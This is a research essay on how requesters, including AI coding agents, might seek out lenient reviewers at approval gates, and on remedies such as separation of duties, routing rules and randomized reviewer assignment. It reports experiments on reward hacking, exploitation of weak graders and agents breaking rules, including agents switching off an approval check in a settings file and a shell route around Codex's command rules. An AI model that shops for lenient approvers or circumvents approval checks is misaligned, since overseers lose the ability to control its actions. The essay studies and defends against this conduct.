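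A company that copies only the experiment's random assignment, and never checks reviewers' decisions, would remove a reason for leniency but give an inattentive reviewer no new reason to read the script. Checking is also harder for approvals than for pollution. A technician can measure the same chimney a few days later, but a second reviewer of the migration might miss the same problem. The plants presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. Similarly, an honest refusal is useful only if it stops the agent from running the script.

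### Who chooses an AI company's auditor?

AI companies will soon be in roughly the same position as the Gujarat plants before the experiment. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements voluntary commitments from September. As Reuters describes the agreement, each company hires its own auditor, which normally means choosing and paying it. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will pick auditors before they know exactly what those standards require.

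Companies can sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their most capable models. They are exempt if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and find nobody suitable. The company appoints the evaluator and must explain its choice to the EU's AI Office. The code has no system for assigning evaluators or paying them from a common fund.

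When a company has to explain its choice of evaluator, the regulator learns who did the testing, which meets the first of Lerner and Tirole's conditions. Whether the regulator also knows how strict that evaluator is will depend on experience, which is limited because the field is young. The AI Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This gives companies some reason to choose a credible evaluator, because a second test might expose a lenient one.

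There are practical reasons to give companies a say in which evaluators qualify, but they could have that without being able to pick the most lenient one. Few organisations can test the most capable models, and some specialise in one kind of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, so random assignment could send a biology question to a cybersecurity firm. Companies also have to trust an evaluator with unreleased models and trade secrets. Listed companies choose their financial auditors too, but those in the US must at least disclose when they change one.

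### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose making the choice of regulator a permanent part of AI regulation. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators that show they can achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. A regulator could lose its licence if its clients missed the government's targets.

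Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI. Private regulators could hire specialists, raise money to develop better tests, and compete to find cheaper ways of reaching the same level of safety. Companies could leave a regulator that was slow or demanded pointless paperwork, much as Rosen found that banks escaped examiners who wanted a quiet life. Competition would improve regulation if the government kept the required outcomes fixed.

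Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, regulators would depend for their income on the companies they regulate. Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger and rely on government licensing to control it, but licensing may not be enough. New York State audited every testing garage at least once in 2010 and revoked 66 licences that year, yet Bennett and colleagues still found more lenient testing where garages had more rivals.

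Outcomes are also harder to observe for AI than for cars, especially when the outcome is a rare disaster. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's have a 0.1% chance. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% for the first and 99% for the second. If neither group caused one in that time, the government would have almost no evidence about which regulator was safer. It would have to judge them by something it can observe more often, such as near misses or how well their tests detect known problems.

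*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theory model to study how the government should pay private regulators. In the model, paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour works badly, because companies learn how much effort the regulators are making and adjust to it, which leaves the regulators little reason to develop better tests. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. Like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, this works only if someone other than the chosen reviewer looks for the misses.

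## Do AI agents learn to seek out the lenient reviewer?

Many of the people and firms in the last two sections knew they wanted a friendly reviewer. An AI agent could acquire the same preference through ordinary training, without any plan to avoid scrutiny. This seems to be untested: searches of preprints, the web and news in early December 2026 found no experiment in which language-model agents choose among reviewers. But a simple model shows how the preference could arise, and several experiments have tested parts of the process.

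### A model with two reviewers

In reinforcement learning, an AI model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the model so that well-rewarded choices become more likely. Suppose a coding agent sends each request either to the project manager, who approves 90% of its requests, or to the database owner, who approves 50%. An approval earns a reward of 1 and a refusal earns nothing. If the agent picks the project manager with probability *π*, then

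expected reward = 0.9*π* + 0.5(1 − *π*).

A single number *θ*, called a logit, sets this probability through the formula *π* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)). At *θ* = 0 the agent picks each reviewer half the time, and a higher *θ* favours the project manager. Each training update changes *θ* by the learning rate times the slope (or gradient) of the expected reward, which is

slope = *π*(1 − *π*)(0.9 − 0.5).

From an even start the slope is 0.1, so with a learning rate of 1 the first update raises *π* from 50% to about 52.5%. Reaching a given *θ* takes roughly (2*θ* + e^*θ* − e^(−*θ*))/0.4 updates. A *π* of 90% corresponds to *θ* = ln 9, or about 2.2, and takes about 33 updates. Reaching 99% takes about 270, because by then the agent rarely tries the database owner and has little left to compare. These figures use expected updates, which average over the chance outcomes of individual decisions. Real training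 uses samples, so its progress would be less steady.

How fast the agent learns depends on the gap between the reviewers' approval rates. If they approved 90% and 85% of requests, the agent would need about 265 updates to reach the same 90% preference. It also depends on how often the agent tries both reviewers. An agent that started by picking the project manager once in a hundred requests would need about 300 updates, and one that never picked the project manager would never learn to prefer them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges that grade answers during training. Some of these judges accept a lone "{" as a correct answer, but a model can learn to exploit that flaw only if it already produces the string sometimes.

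The calculation has no term for leniency, so the agent can learn to pick the project manager without knowing that the project manager can't read database code. That choice only has to earn a reward more often than the other. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a general version of this result. If a trait of a model's outputs can be scored from the text alone, an update changes the trait's average by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each output's probability. Biologists use the same formula, the Price equation, to describe natural selection. In the two-reviewer model, the slope equals the covariance between picking the project manager and getting an approval.

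Soubki and colleagues also tested the formula on a small language model. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included another person's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test questions. Following suggestions had often led to correct answers, so training strengthened the habit without rewarding it directly. An agent rewarded for finished tasks could come to favour a lenient reviewer in the same way. However, the tested model had only half a billion parameters, and one better at arithmetic might have relied less on the suggestions.

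The figure of 33 updates is not a forecast for real agents. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in AI judges. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit biases less related to the task. Picking a reviewer is closely tied to getting a request approved, so an agent might learn it fairly early, but a step in that experiment is not equivalent to an update in the two-reviewer model.

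The model also uses a single logit for every request, while a language model can choose a different reviewer for each kind of request. If two reviewers approve the same share of requests overall, the slope is zero and the agent in the model learns nothing. A real agent could still learn to send database scripts to the reviewer who doesn't read them and spending requests to the one who doesn't watch the budget.

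### When the model applies

The result depends on three conditions: the agent makes the choice, it can tell the reviewers apart, and its reward follows approval.

In current coding tools, the user usually chooses who reviews requests by setting the review mode. In *FABRIC*'s artificial scenario, the agent picks approvers itself and learns from the result of each request, so one approval can affect which approver it picks next. The agent also collects approvers' complaints about requests that should have gone to somebody else, which could counteract approver shopping if the agent gave those complaints enough weight.

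To tell reviewers apart, an agent needs some cue that predicts their decisions, such as a name, a job title or a record of past approvals. Hiding the reviewer's identity would remove most of these cues.

Training can reward an agent for getting approval even if developers never reward approval directly. If an agent is rewarded for finishing a task and needs permission to finish it, it loses the reward when a reviewer refuses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that developers often judge deployed agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users express disapproval. The paper argues that a feedback loop could form, in which tired overseers approve requests quickly and further training on those approvals reinforces whatever got past them. It does not measure whether this happens.

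A lenient reviewer may also become easier to satisfy during training, as the agent learns which mistakes that reviewer overlooks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models trained with a weak AI grader and a strong one. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the model with the weak grader improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. The model with the strong grader kept improving until training ended. The experimenters assigned the graders, but an agent that could choose might pick the weak one and then learn its errors.

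### Penalties for later harm

An agent that loses reward when an approved action does damage may learn the opposite preference. Suppose one request in ten is dangerous. As with the migration earlier, the project manager approves half of the dangerous requests and the database owner a tenth. Then 5% of all requests sent to the project manager end in harm, compared with 1% of those sent to the owner. If each harmful action costs the agent *L* points, the slope becomes

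slope = *π*(1 − *π*)(0.4 − 0.04*L*).

The slope turns negative when *L* is above 10. With *L* = 20 it is as steep as the original but in the opposite direction, and the agent picks the database owner 90% of the time after about 33 updates. The penalty has to be this large because the owner in this example also refuses almost half of the safe requests, and the agent loses a point for each of those refusals.

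The training program also has to apply the penalty to the action that caused the harm, but the billing system may not fail until the next invoices go out, long after the program has scored the attempt. If the developers trace only 40% of the harm back to the action that caused it, a penalty of 20 works like a penalty of 8, and the agent starts to favour the project manager again. An agent might also respond to the penalty by no longer proposing dangerous actions. It would then have no reason to avoid the project manager, but its choice of reviewer would matter much less.

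Overman and Bayati provide some evidence that an agent can learn to seek oversight. They trained agents on simulated tasks in which acting without asking could have bad consequences. In all ten successful runs, the agent asked the human in at least 97.9% of risky situations, up from about 85% early in training. One run also asked in 19.3% of safe situations, which lowered its score because the reward penalized unnecessary questions. Only one human was available, so the agents learned when to ask but had no choice of reviewer.

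Stating a penalty in the agent's instructions is less reliable than building it into the reward. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt contained only the rule, ten models followed it every time. The researchers then added that the fine was $2,400 and that an audit was unlikely to catch a violation. Five models still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash complied in 34% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in 48%. These two models seem to have treated the small, unlikely fine as the price of breaking the rule. An instruction such as "choosing an unqualified reviewer may count against you" could have a similar effect.

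### Learning from memory

An agent that keeps notes on past requests can also learn whom to ask without further training. Suppose it has notes on five requests to the project manager and five to the database owner, which it could collect in an afternoon. With the same approval rates as before, there is about an 88% chance that the project manager approved more of them. If so, an agent that looks through its notes for what worked would pick the project manager.

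*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a related effect in agents given a memory of earlier cases and their outcomes. The agents sometimes followed simple rules associated with past success, even when those rules didn't serve the user. In one simulated series of customer requests, an agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and the study suggests that a single incident like this can trigger worse behaviour later. Without the memory, none of the models behaved unsafely in these tests. The remembered successes were ratings and completed tasks, not approvals from particular reviewers.

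One agent's success may also influence others. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) describes Sumer Vaid's experiments with 20,111 agents from six AI models. After seeing a cheating solution accepted, 94% of coding agents copied one, and the behaviour continued on new problems and after a rejection. If a company's agents share a log of approvals, one quick yes from the project manager could affect where they all send their requests.

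### Learning to defer

Researchers already study how an AI system can learn whom to ask, but with a different aim. In "learning to defer", a system passes a case it is unsure about to a human expert or a stronger model. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) defines the problem for several experts as assigning each case to the most appropriate one while balancing accuracy against cost. In 2023, according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Verma and colleagues became the first to adapt one common approach to several experts, extending single-expert methods that included one Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020.

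The two reviewers show how much the aim matters. Suppose the system pays 1 point when a reviewer refuses a safe request and *w* points when a reviewer approves a dangerous one. With the numbers above, the average cost per request is

- 0.05 + 0.05*w* for the project manager
- 0.41 + 0.01*w* for the database owner

The owner is the better choice when *w* is above 9. Below that, even a system that learns to defer should pick the project manager, because the owner blocks so much harmless work. An agent rewarded only for approvals picks the project manager no matter how large *w* is.

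This threshold matches the earlier one. An agent that earns 1 point for the approval and loses 10 for the harm ends up with a net loss of 9. A large enough penalty, applied every time, would therefore teach the agent to defer instead of shopping for an approver.

In practice, it is hard to know when to apply the penalty. The standard methods learn from examples with known correct answers, and many also need every expert's answer to every example. An approval gate produces little such data. If the database owner refuses the migration, nobody finds out whether it would have broken anything or what the on-call engineer would have decided.

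*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns as it goes, choosing one expert at a time and paying for each answer. An inaccurate expert can still be useful if the system learns to correct the answers, for example by lowering estimates that are always too high. Early errors can lead the system to stop consulting such an expert before it has learned the correction, so the paper's method allows for this when choosing an expert. An agent at an approval gate could likewise give up on a strict reviewer after a few refusals, before it has learned what that reviewer looks for in a request. But the system in the paper tries to reduce its errors, which gives it a reason to return to the expert, while an agent that seeks only approval has a reason to return to a strict reviewer only if that reviewer would approve better requests.

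### An agent that chooses whom to ask

The experiment closest to a direct test used a much simpler agent than today's AI agents. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) placed an agent on a small grid where it could ask either its mother or its father which career to follow. The first parent it asked decided the career. If the answer was banker, the agent earned 10 points for reaching a pile of money, and if the answer was doctor, it earned 1 point for reaching a stethoscope. It lost 0.1 points for each move. The father was one square away and the mother was two.

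The agent learned to seek an easy answer, avoid asking or prefer a quick answer, depending on what it could predict about the parents' answers. When the mother would say banker and the father doctor, it learned to walk to the mother and back before collecting the money, which earned it 9.5 points. Asking the father was quicker but would have earned it only 0.7. When both parents would say doctor, the agent learned not to ask. Each career counted for half until it asked, so it went straight to the money for a nominal 4.9 points. In a third version, the agent couldn't predict either answer and asked the father because he was nearer, although the designers had defined the mother's answer as the correct one.

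Armstrong and colleagues call a process "riggable" if the agent's actions can change its expected result. An approval gate is riggable if the chance of approval depends on which reviewer the agent asks. The version with unpredictable parents was not riggable, because both parents were equally likely to say banker, but the agent still chose whose answer counted. Similarly, when reviewers approve at equal rates, an agent may still be able to pick the quickest one instead of the best informed.

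This agent chose whom to ask, but it had only 36 possible states and used no language. The parents also set its goal, whereas a reviewer judges a request. In the version where it sought out the mother, her answer was correct by the designers' definition, so the only harm was a few wasted moves. The experiment shows what a learning agent will do if its reward depends on whom it asks, but not whether training real coding agents creates such a reward.

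### Evidence from language models

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model can learn which evaluators are easy to please. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed personal problems such as drug use. Only 2% of them had traits suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users gave good ratings when the model encouraged their harmful habits. The model learned to encourage them while still behaving appropriately with most other users. The result didn't depend on describing these users as gullible. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

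So a model can learn to recognise a rare, easily pleased evaluator from small cues and change what it says to that person. But it couldn't choose whom to talk to, which is what an approver shopper does. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model normally has no information about the paid annotators who rate its answers, so it can't target them individually. An agent that reads a company directory before requesting approval has much more information about its possible reviewers.

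In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader wants. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other's said that it rewards honesty. In a coding task that forced a choice between the two, the late snapshot broke a promise to its supervisor 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task done, and 9% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For the early snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, so beliefs about the grader affected behaviour more after further training.

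This makes approver shopping more plausible, because a model that acts on its beliefs about one grader could also use such beliefs to choose between two. But the model in the experiment had no such choice, and the snapshots were not the o3 that OpenAI released. Before reading any documents, the late snapshot already broke the promise about as often as the copy with the 87% figure, so the documents mainly made the other copy more honest. Beliefs about a strict grader may improve behaviour at least as much as beliefs about a lenient one worsen it.

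In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents behave under different kinds of supervision. They gave agents three jobs that were impossible without breaking a written rule. One was to release a new version of some software, which required an approval token that the release manager hadn't issued. The researchers urged the agents to keep going until the job was done, and a scripted user replied at each checkpoint.

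| User's reply | Three open-weight models | One commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| "Okay, continue" | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Expresses trust and delegates | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Asks why the agent is confident | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The table shows how often the agents broke the rule. The open-weight models broke it far more often under a trusting user than under a questioning one. The difference between a silent user and a questioning one is small enough to be chance. The commercial model, GPT-5.6-luna, did worst under a silent user, but each of its figures comes from only 48 runs. Lee and colleagues assigned the users, so the results can't show whether an agent would seek out a trusting one. They do suggest that an agent with a trusting user might behave worse as well as face less resistance. Some agents in the release job avoided the reviewer altogether by switching off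 the approval check in a settings file, which stated that only the release manager could change it.

OpenAI has data that might show similar behavior in real use. Trębacz and colleagues write that the company monitors Codex for attempts to game its AI reviewer, and that such attempts are one reason for the limit on repeated refusals. They don't report how many attempts it has found. Codex faces a single AI reviewer in that mode, so even a full count wouldn't show how it would choose among several.

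### What a direct test would look like

A direct test would put an agent in a simulated company with eight scripted reviewers, one for each combination of lenient or strict, expert or non-expert, and fast or slow. A directory would list each reviewer's field, usual response time, and a sample of past decisions, so the agent could work out who was lenient without being told.

All eight reviewers should approve 95% of safe requests. Otherwise an agent might avoid strict reviewers just because they block harmless work, as the database owner does in the two-reviewer model. The strict reviewers would approve 10% of risky requests and the lenient ones 60%. Experts would explain any problem they found and suggest a safer version, while the others would return only a verdict. This would give an agent trying to do the job well a reason to choose an expert.

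Each request would have a risky version and a safe one. In the migration example, the agent would have just seen either that the billing system reads the rows it is about to delete, or that nothing reads them. The agent has to know about the danger before it picks a reviewer, because otherwise the danger can't affect its choice.

The researchers would then estimate how much each quality attracts the agent, using a standard model of choice:

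probability of choosing reviewer *j* ∝ exp(*a* × lenient*ⱼ* + *b* × expert*ⱼ* + *c* × fast*ⱼ*)

Each quality equals 1 if the reviewer has it and 0 if not. The researchers would fit *a*, *b* and *c* separately for safe and risky requests. The best measure of approver shopping is *a* for risky requests minus *a* for safe ones. Subtracting matters because an agent might favor lenient reviewers for an irrelevant reason, such as their position in the directory, which should affect both kinds of request equally. An agent that seeks expertise would have a high *b*, especially for risky requests, and one that seeks quick answers would have a high *c* for both kinds.

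The test wouldn't need to be large. Suppose an agent can choose between a lenient and a strict reviewer who are equally expert and fast, and it picks the lenient one for 50% of safe requests and 60% of risky ones. About 390 independent choices on safe requests and 390 on risky ones would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

To find out where a preference comes from, the researchers would compare several groups of agents:

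- agents with no extra training and no memory of past requests
- agents with no extra training but a log of their past approvals
- agents trained with a reward for each approval
- agents trained with a reward for each finished task
- agents trained with the same reward for finished tasks and a penalty for harm
- agents trained with a reward for each approval, but with reviewers assigned at random

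The random group shows what training does when the agent has no choice of reviewer to learn from. The researchers should also record how often each agent picks each reviewer before training. If an agent never tried the lenient reviewers, they could infer little from a null result about how it would behave after trying them.

After training, the agents should face a new directory with different names. An agent that had only learned that a particular reviewer says yes would have no preference among the new reviewers, but one that had learned to look for reviewers with many approvals would still seek them out, and could do so at a company it had never seen.

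The agents' explanations would be weak evidence. The models that Williams and colleagues trained usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so an agent might sincerely describe the project manager as "the most responsive stakeholder". The agents might also notice that they are being tested. When Højmark and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a prompt describing a conflict between grader and user, the model treated it as a test and sided with the user. The experiment should therefore make choosing a reviewer a minor step in a long, ordinary task.

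The comparison between groups would also suggest a remedy. If only the agents trained on approvals or finished tasks sought out lenient reviewers, developers could try changing the reward. If untrained agents with a log did so too, changing the reward might not be enough, and companies would have to restrict what the agent remembers about reviewers or which ones it can choose.

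## How can the choice be taken away from the requester?

The oldest restriction on who may approve a request is separation of duties. Saltzer and Schroeder brought a version of it into computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They preferred a lock that needs two keys, because different people can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust will open it. Clark and Wilson took the idea from accounting in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). If different employees order goods, record their arrival and pay the bill, a thief needs accomplices to make the company pay for goods that never arrived. Under control AC-5 in NIST SP 800-53, the US standards agency's catalogue of security controls, organisations identify the duties that need separating and set access rights to match.

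The rule comes in a static and a dynamic version. Under the static rule, a person's role determines whether they may approve. For example, people who write migrations may never approve any. Under the dynamic rule, approval depends on who wrote the particular migration, so an engineer who writes migrations may approve a colleague's but not their own. The static rule is easier to enforce because the system only has to check a role, but if the database owner also writes migrations, the company loses its best reviewer for everyone else's. The dynamic rule keeps the owner available but needs a reliable record of who wrote each migration and, if an agent wrote it, who asked for it.

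Neither version stops approver shopping. The developer in the migration example isn't one of the three approvers, so a ban on self-approval changes nothing. With the approval probabilities used earlier (0.1 for the database owner, 0.2 for the on-call engineer and 0.5 for the project manager), the developer can still get a dangerous migration approved half the time by picking the project manager. If the on-call engineer had written the script, the ban would remove a fairly strict reviewer and leave the most lenient one. Clark and Wilson noted a related weakness, that employees can collude, and suggested choosing the people for an operation at random so that collusion works only by chance.

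### Two approvals instead of one

A company can also require two approvals, but two badly chosen reviewers may be no safer than one well-chosen reviewer. Suppose the developer picks the two most lenient reviewers, the project manager and the on-call engineer. If they decide independently, both approve a dangerous migration with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, the same as the database owner alone. If the project manager approves everything the on-call engineer would approve, the probability is 0.20, twice the database owner's.

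The EU's AI Act requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it considers the check disproportionate. The check was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone it to 2 December 2027, along with other rules for high-risk systems. The organisation that uses the system still picks the two people, but the competence requirement would rule out someone like the project manager, who can't read what they are approving.

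### When agents can approve one another

Separation of duties assumes that the proposer and the approver are different parties. This is easy to check for people but harder for agents, because one agent can start another and one user can control both. Jing quotes an industry analysis warning that agents can in effect approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured how much separation coding agents really have. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of passwords. For each outcome, they looked for the smallest group of participants (the user, agents or AI reviewers) that could cause it. They did this for 13 configurations of Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI.

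In Codex's default mode and in Auto-review, 597 of the 599 outcomes were possible. The agent could achieve 318 of them alone, and the other 279 also needed a reviewer. In Full Access, the agent could achieve all 599 alone. Switching to Full Access therefore made only two more outcomes possible, but it removed the reviewer from 279 others. The user normally makes that switch.

Even the figure of 279 overstates the separation. In the default mode, the second participant is the user who gave the agent the task, and Chen and colleagues count even a careless or dependent reviewer as a separate participant. In Auto-review, the AI reviewer could also achieve 134 of the outcomes by itself, so it can do more than review requests.

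Adding more agents doesn't necessarily add a check. When a Codex agent starts a helper, the helper gets the same permissions and approval settings, so another agent can now do the same things. Chen and colleagues call this replicating authority instead of separating it. In OpenCode, a helper meant only for exploring code could achieve all 537 outcomes that the main agent could, without anyone's approval. Gemini CLI's optional AI reviewer, by contrast, did add a check. Outside the planning mode, all but 11 of the 552 possible outcomes required its approval, in addition to any confirmation by the user.

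An agent can also avoid an approval gate by reaching the same result another way. Codex's command rules catch forced deletions, but Chen and colleagues found that an agent could start an ordinary shell, which the rules allowed, and then type the deletion into it, where the rules no longer applied. This let the agent delete files in the project folder without a reviewer. It didn't work outside that folder because the sandbox still blocked the shell. Chen and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI in September 2026.

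GitHub has a rule for cases where the person who controls an agent also reviews its work. When GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, writes a pull request for a developer, that developer's approval doesn't count toward the number the project requires, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Another reviewer must therefore approve it. GitHub's earlier instructions were clearer that the rule applies to whoever asked Copilot for the work.

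That other reviewer may not have to be a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators can let Copilot's approval count as a required one. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's coding agent. GitHub doesn't say whether Copilot's approval can count for a pull request that Copilot wrote. If it can, a developer could get the migration written and approved without a second person seeing it. A company that turns the option on should at least exclude its migrations folder.

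### Letting a rule pick the reviewer

A routing rule assigns the reviewer based on the type of action and who owns whatever it affects. For example, any script that deletes rows could go to the table's owner, or to a named deputy if the owner is away, without the developer filling in a form. The system has to enforce the rule and store it where the requester can't change it.

Telling an agent to get approval isn't enough. Jing gave three language models a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action, but when asked to rule on a set of commands, they let 78.1% of the dangerous operations through. Jing instead has a separate program make the decision, with its policy and records stored where the agent can't write. Without any controls, 98.3% of 117 disguised attacks succeeded. The success rate fell to 43.6% with a simple check of the command's text, 30.8% with the full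 set of checks, and 7.7% with an operating-system sandbox as well. A partial rerun on the real sandbox gave 7.6%, although different attacks got through.

These figures count every request for human approval as granted, so the low final number comes from actions that the policy or the sandbox blocks without asking anyone. A requester can't shop for an approver if no ordinary approval can lift the block. The system also stopped 6 of 54 harmless tasks. Jing didn't test agents that work together to get around the rules.

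Jing also ties each approval to the exact contents of the script and lets the agent use it only once. Otherwise an agent could get a harmless migration approved, even by the strictest reviewer, and then run a different script under that approval.

A requester who can't choose the reviewer may try to change the rule instead. On GitHub, Cursor's routing agent reads the list of code owners from the main copy of the project, not from the proposed change, so a developer can't avoid the database owner's review by removing the owner's name in the same pull request as the migration. If a pull request would loosen an approval policy, the agent judges it under the old version, or requires human review if it can't find that version.

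The developer could still split the work into two pull requests, one that changes the policy this week and one with the migration next week. The old policy governs only the first, so the protection is only as strong as that policy's rule about who may change it. A sensible rule would require the database owner's consent before anyone removes them from the policy.

Requesters may also be able to avoid scrutiny by adding changes after a review. Cursor's routing agent can approve low-risk pull requests itself, taking into account the findings of Cursor's bug-finding tool. If a team has set that tool to run only once per pull request, it skips later changes, and the routing agent decides without its findings. A developer could submit a clean version first and add the risky part afterwards. GitHub avoids this by cancelling Copilot's approval whenever someone adds new changes.

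### Who labels the request?

Even a strict routing rule can send a request to the wrong reviewer if the request is mislabeled. If an agent enters "routine maintenance" as the type of change, for example, a migration that deletes customer records may go to the project manager. The agent may not intend this, since "tidy up the customer records" sounds like maintenance.

Academic conferences have a similar problem. Their software matches papers with reviewers partly by comparing texts, and a study described by the Peer Review Congress simulated authors who exploit this. The researchers used a language model to add background sentences and keywords from a chosen reviewer's field to a paper's abstract, so that the software would rate that reviewer as a better match. A coding agent could tailor the description of its own migration to a chosen reviewer in the same way.

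The remedy is to base the risk label on what the action can do. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents in which every tool can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of operations, such as writing a file or contacting a website. The system computes a tool's risk level from the operations it uses. The agent may use a tool without review if the system can undo the tool's effects or a person has limited their reach in advance. Every other call goes to review by default. A tool's declared risk level can be higher than the computed one, but if it is lower, the system will not start.

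This works well for narrow tools and less well for broad ones. A general command line can do almost anything, so by default L3M sends every use of it for review, even harmless ones. The computed level also determines only whether a request needs review, not who should review it. To route the migration to the database owner, a company would need to know which tables the script changes. It could find out by first running the script on a copy of the database, much as Wu and colleagues' system does with commands.

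An agent may also avoid a threshold by splitting its work. If only deletions of more than 1,000 rows go to the database owner for review, an agent can delete 900 rows at a time, perhaps because smaller batches cause fewer errors. The threshold should therefore apply to the total number of rows deleted during the task.

### Drawing the reviewer at random

If a requester can still influence a routing rule, the company can limit the effect by assigning reviewers partly at random. The best-developed method comes from academic peer review, where some researchers have colluded by getting themselves assigned to each other's papers and then recommending them. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes capping the probability that any particular reviewer gets any particular paper.

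Their method starts with a score *S* for how well each reviewer *r* fits each paper *p*. It then picks the probability *F* of each pairing so as to

maximise the sum of *S*ᵣₚ × *F*ᵣₚ over all pairs, with every *F*ᵣₚ ≤ *q*,

where *q* is the cap. Each paper must also get the right number of reviewers, and no reviewer may get too many papers. A second step draws an actual assignment that matches these probabilities.

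For a single request with one reviewer, the best-fitting candidate gets the maximum allowed probability, *q*, as does the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the fit scores for the migration are 0.9 for the database owner, 0.8 for the on-call engineer and 0.6 for the project manager. With a cap of 0.5, the owner and the engineer each have an even chance, and the expected fit is 0.85. With a cap of one third, all three are equally likely, and the expected fit falls to 0.77. The cap can't go any lower, because the three probabilities would add up to less than 1.

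Whether it is worth accepting a less suitable reviewer depends on how easily the requester can manipulate the scores. The table uses the earlier approval probabilities to compare honest scores with scores the agent has manipulated to make the project manager look like the best fit.

| Cap | Expected fit (honest scores) | Dangerous migration approved, honest scores | Dangerous migration approved, manipulated scores |
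|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 15% | 30% |
| One third | 0.77 | 27% | 27% |

If the scores are honest, any randomness makes things worse, since it sometimes replaces the best reviewer with a weaker one. If the agent manipulates the scores, the cap of 0.5 cuts the risk from 50% to 30%. The cap lowers the overall risk if the agent manipulates the scores for more than one in five dangerous requests. A completely even draw beats the cap only if the agent manipulates more than about 78% of them. So a company should mostly just follow its rules if they are hard to game, and add randomness as protection if they are easier to game.

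The cap sacrificed little of the fit between reviewers and papers on real conference data. Using data from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, Jecmen and colleagues kept 90.8% of the best possible total fit with a cap of 50%. The conference platform OpenReview has offered the method since 2021. AAAI, a large AI conference, used it in 2022 with a cap of 52% to assign 8,450 papers among 3,145 senior reviewers. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) estimated that looser caps at AAAI would have raised reviewers' self-rated expertise only slightly, and that removing the 50% cap at a workshop with 35 reviewers would have made little difference.

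Taking the choice of reviewer away from the requester might cause more problems at a company than at a conference. A conference with thousands of reviewers usually has several who know a subject about equally well, but the database owner may be the only person at a company who knows that the billing system reads the old rows. Asking reviewers to rate their own expertise could also fail to reveal the problem, because an on-call engineer who has never heard of that connection would not know to give themselves a lower rating.

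The cap can differ between pairs. Conference organisers can set it low where a reviewer and an author have worked together, and a company could set it to zero for anyone who reports to the developer. Jecmen and colleagues also show how to avoid assigning two reviewers from the same institution to the same paper. A company that requires two approvals could use the same method to avoid drawing two AI reviewers from one developer, since models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes.

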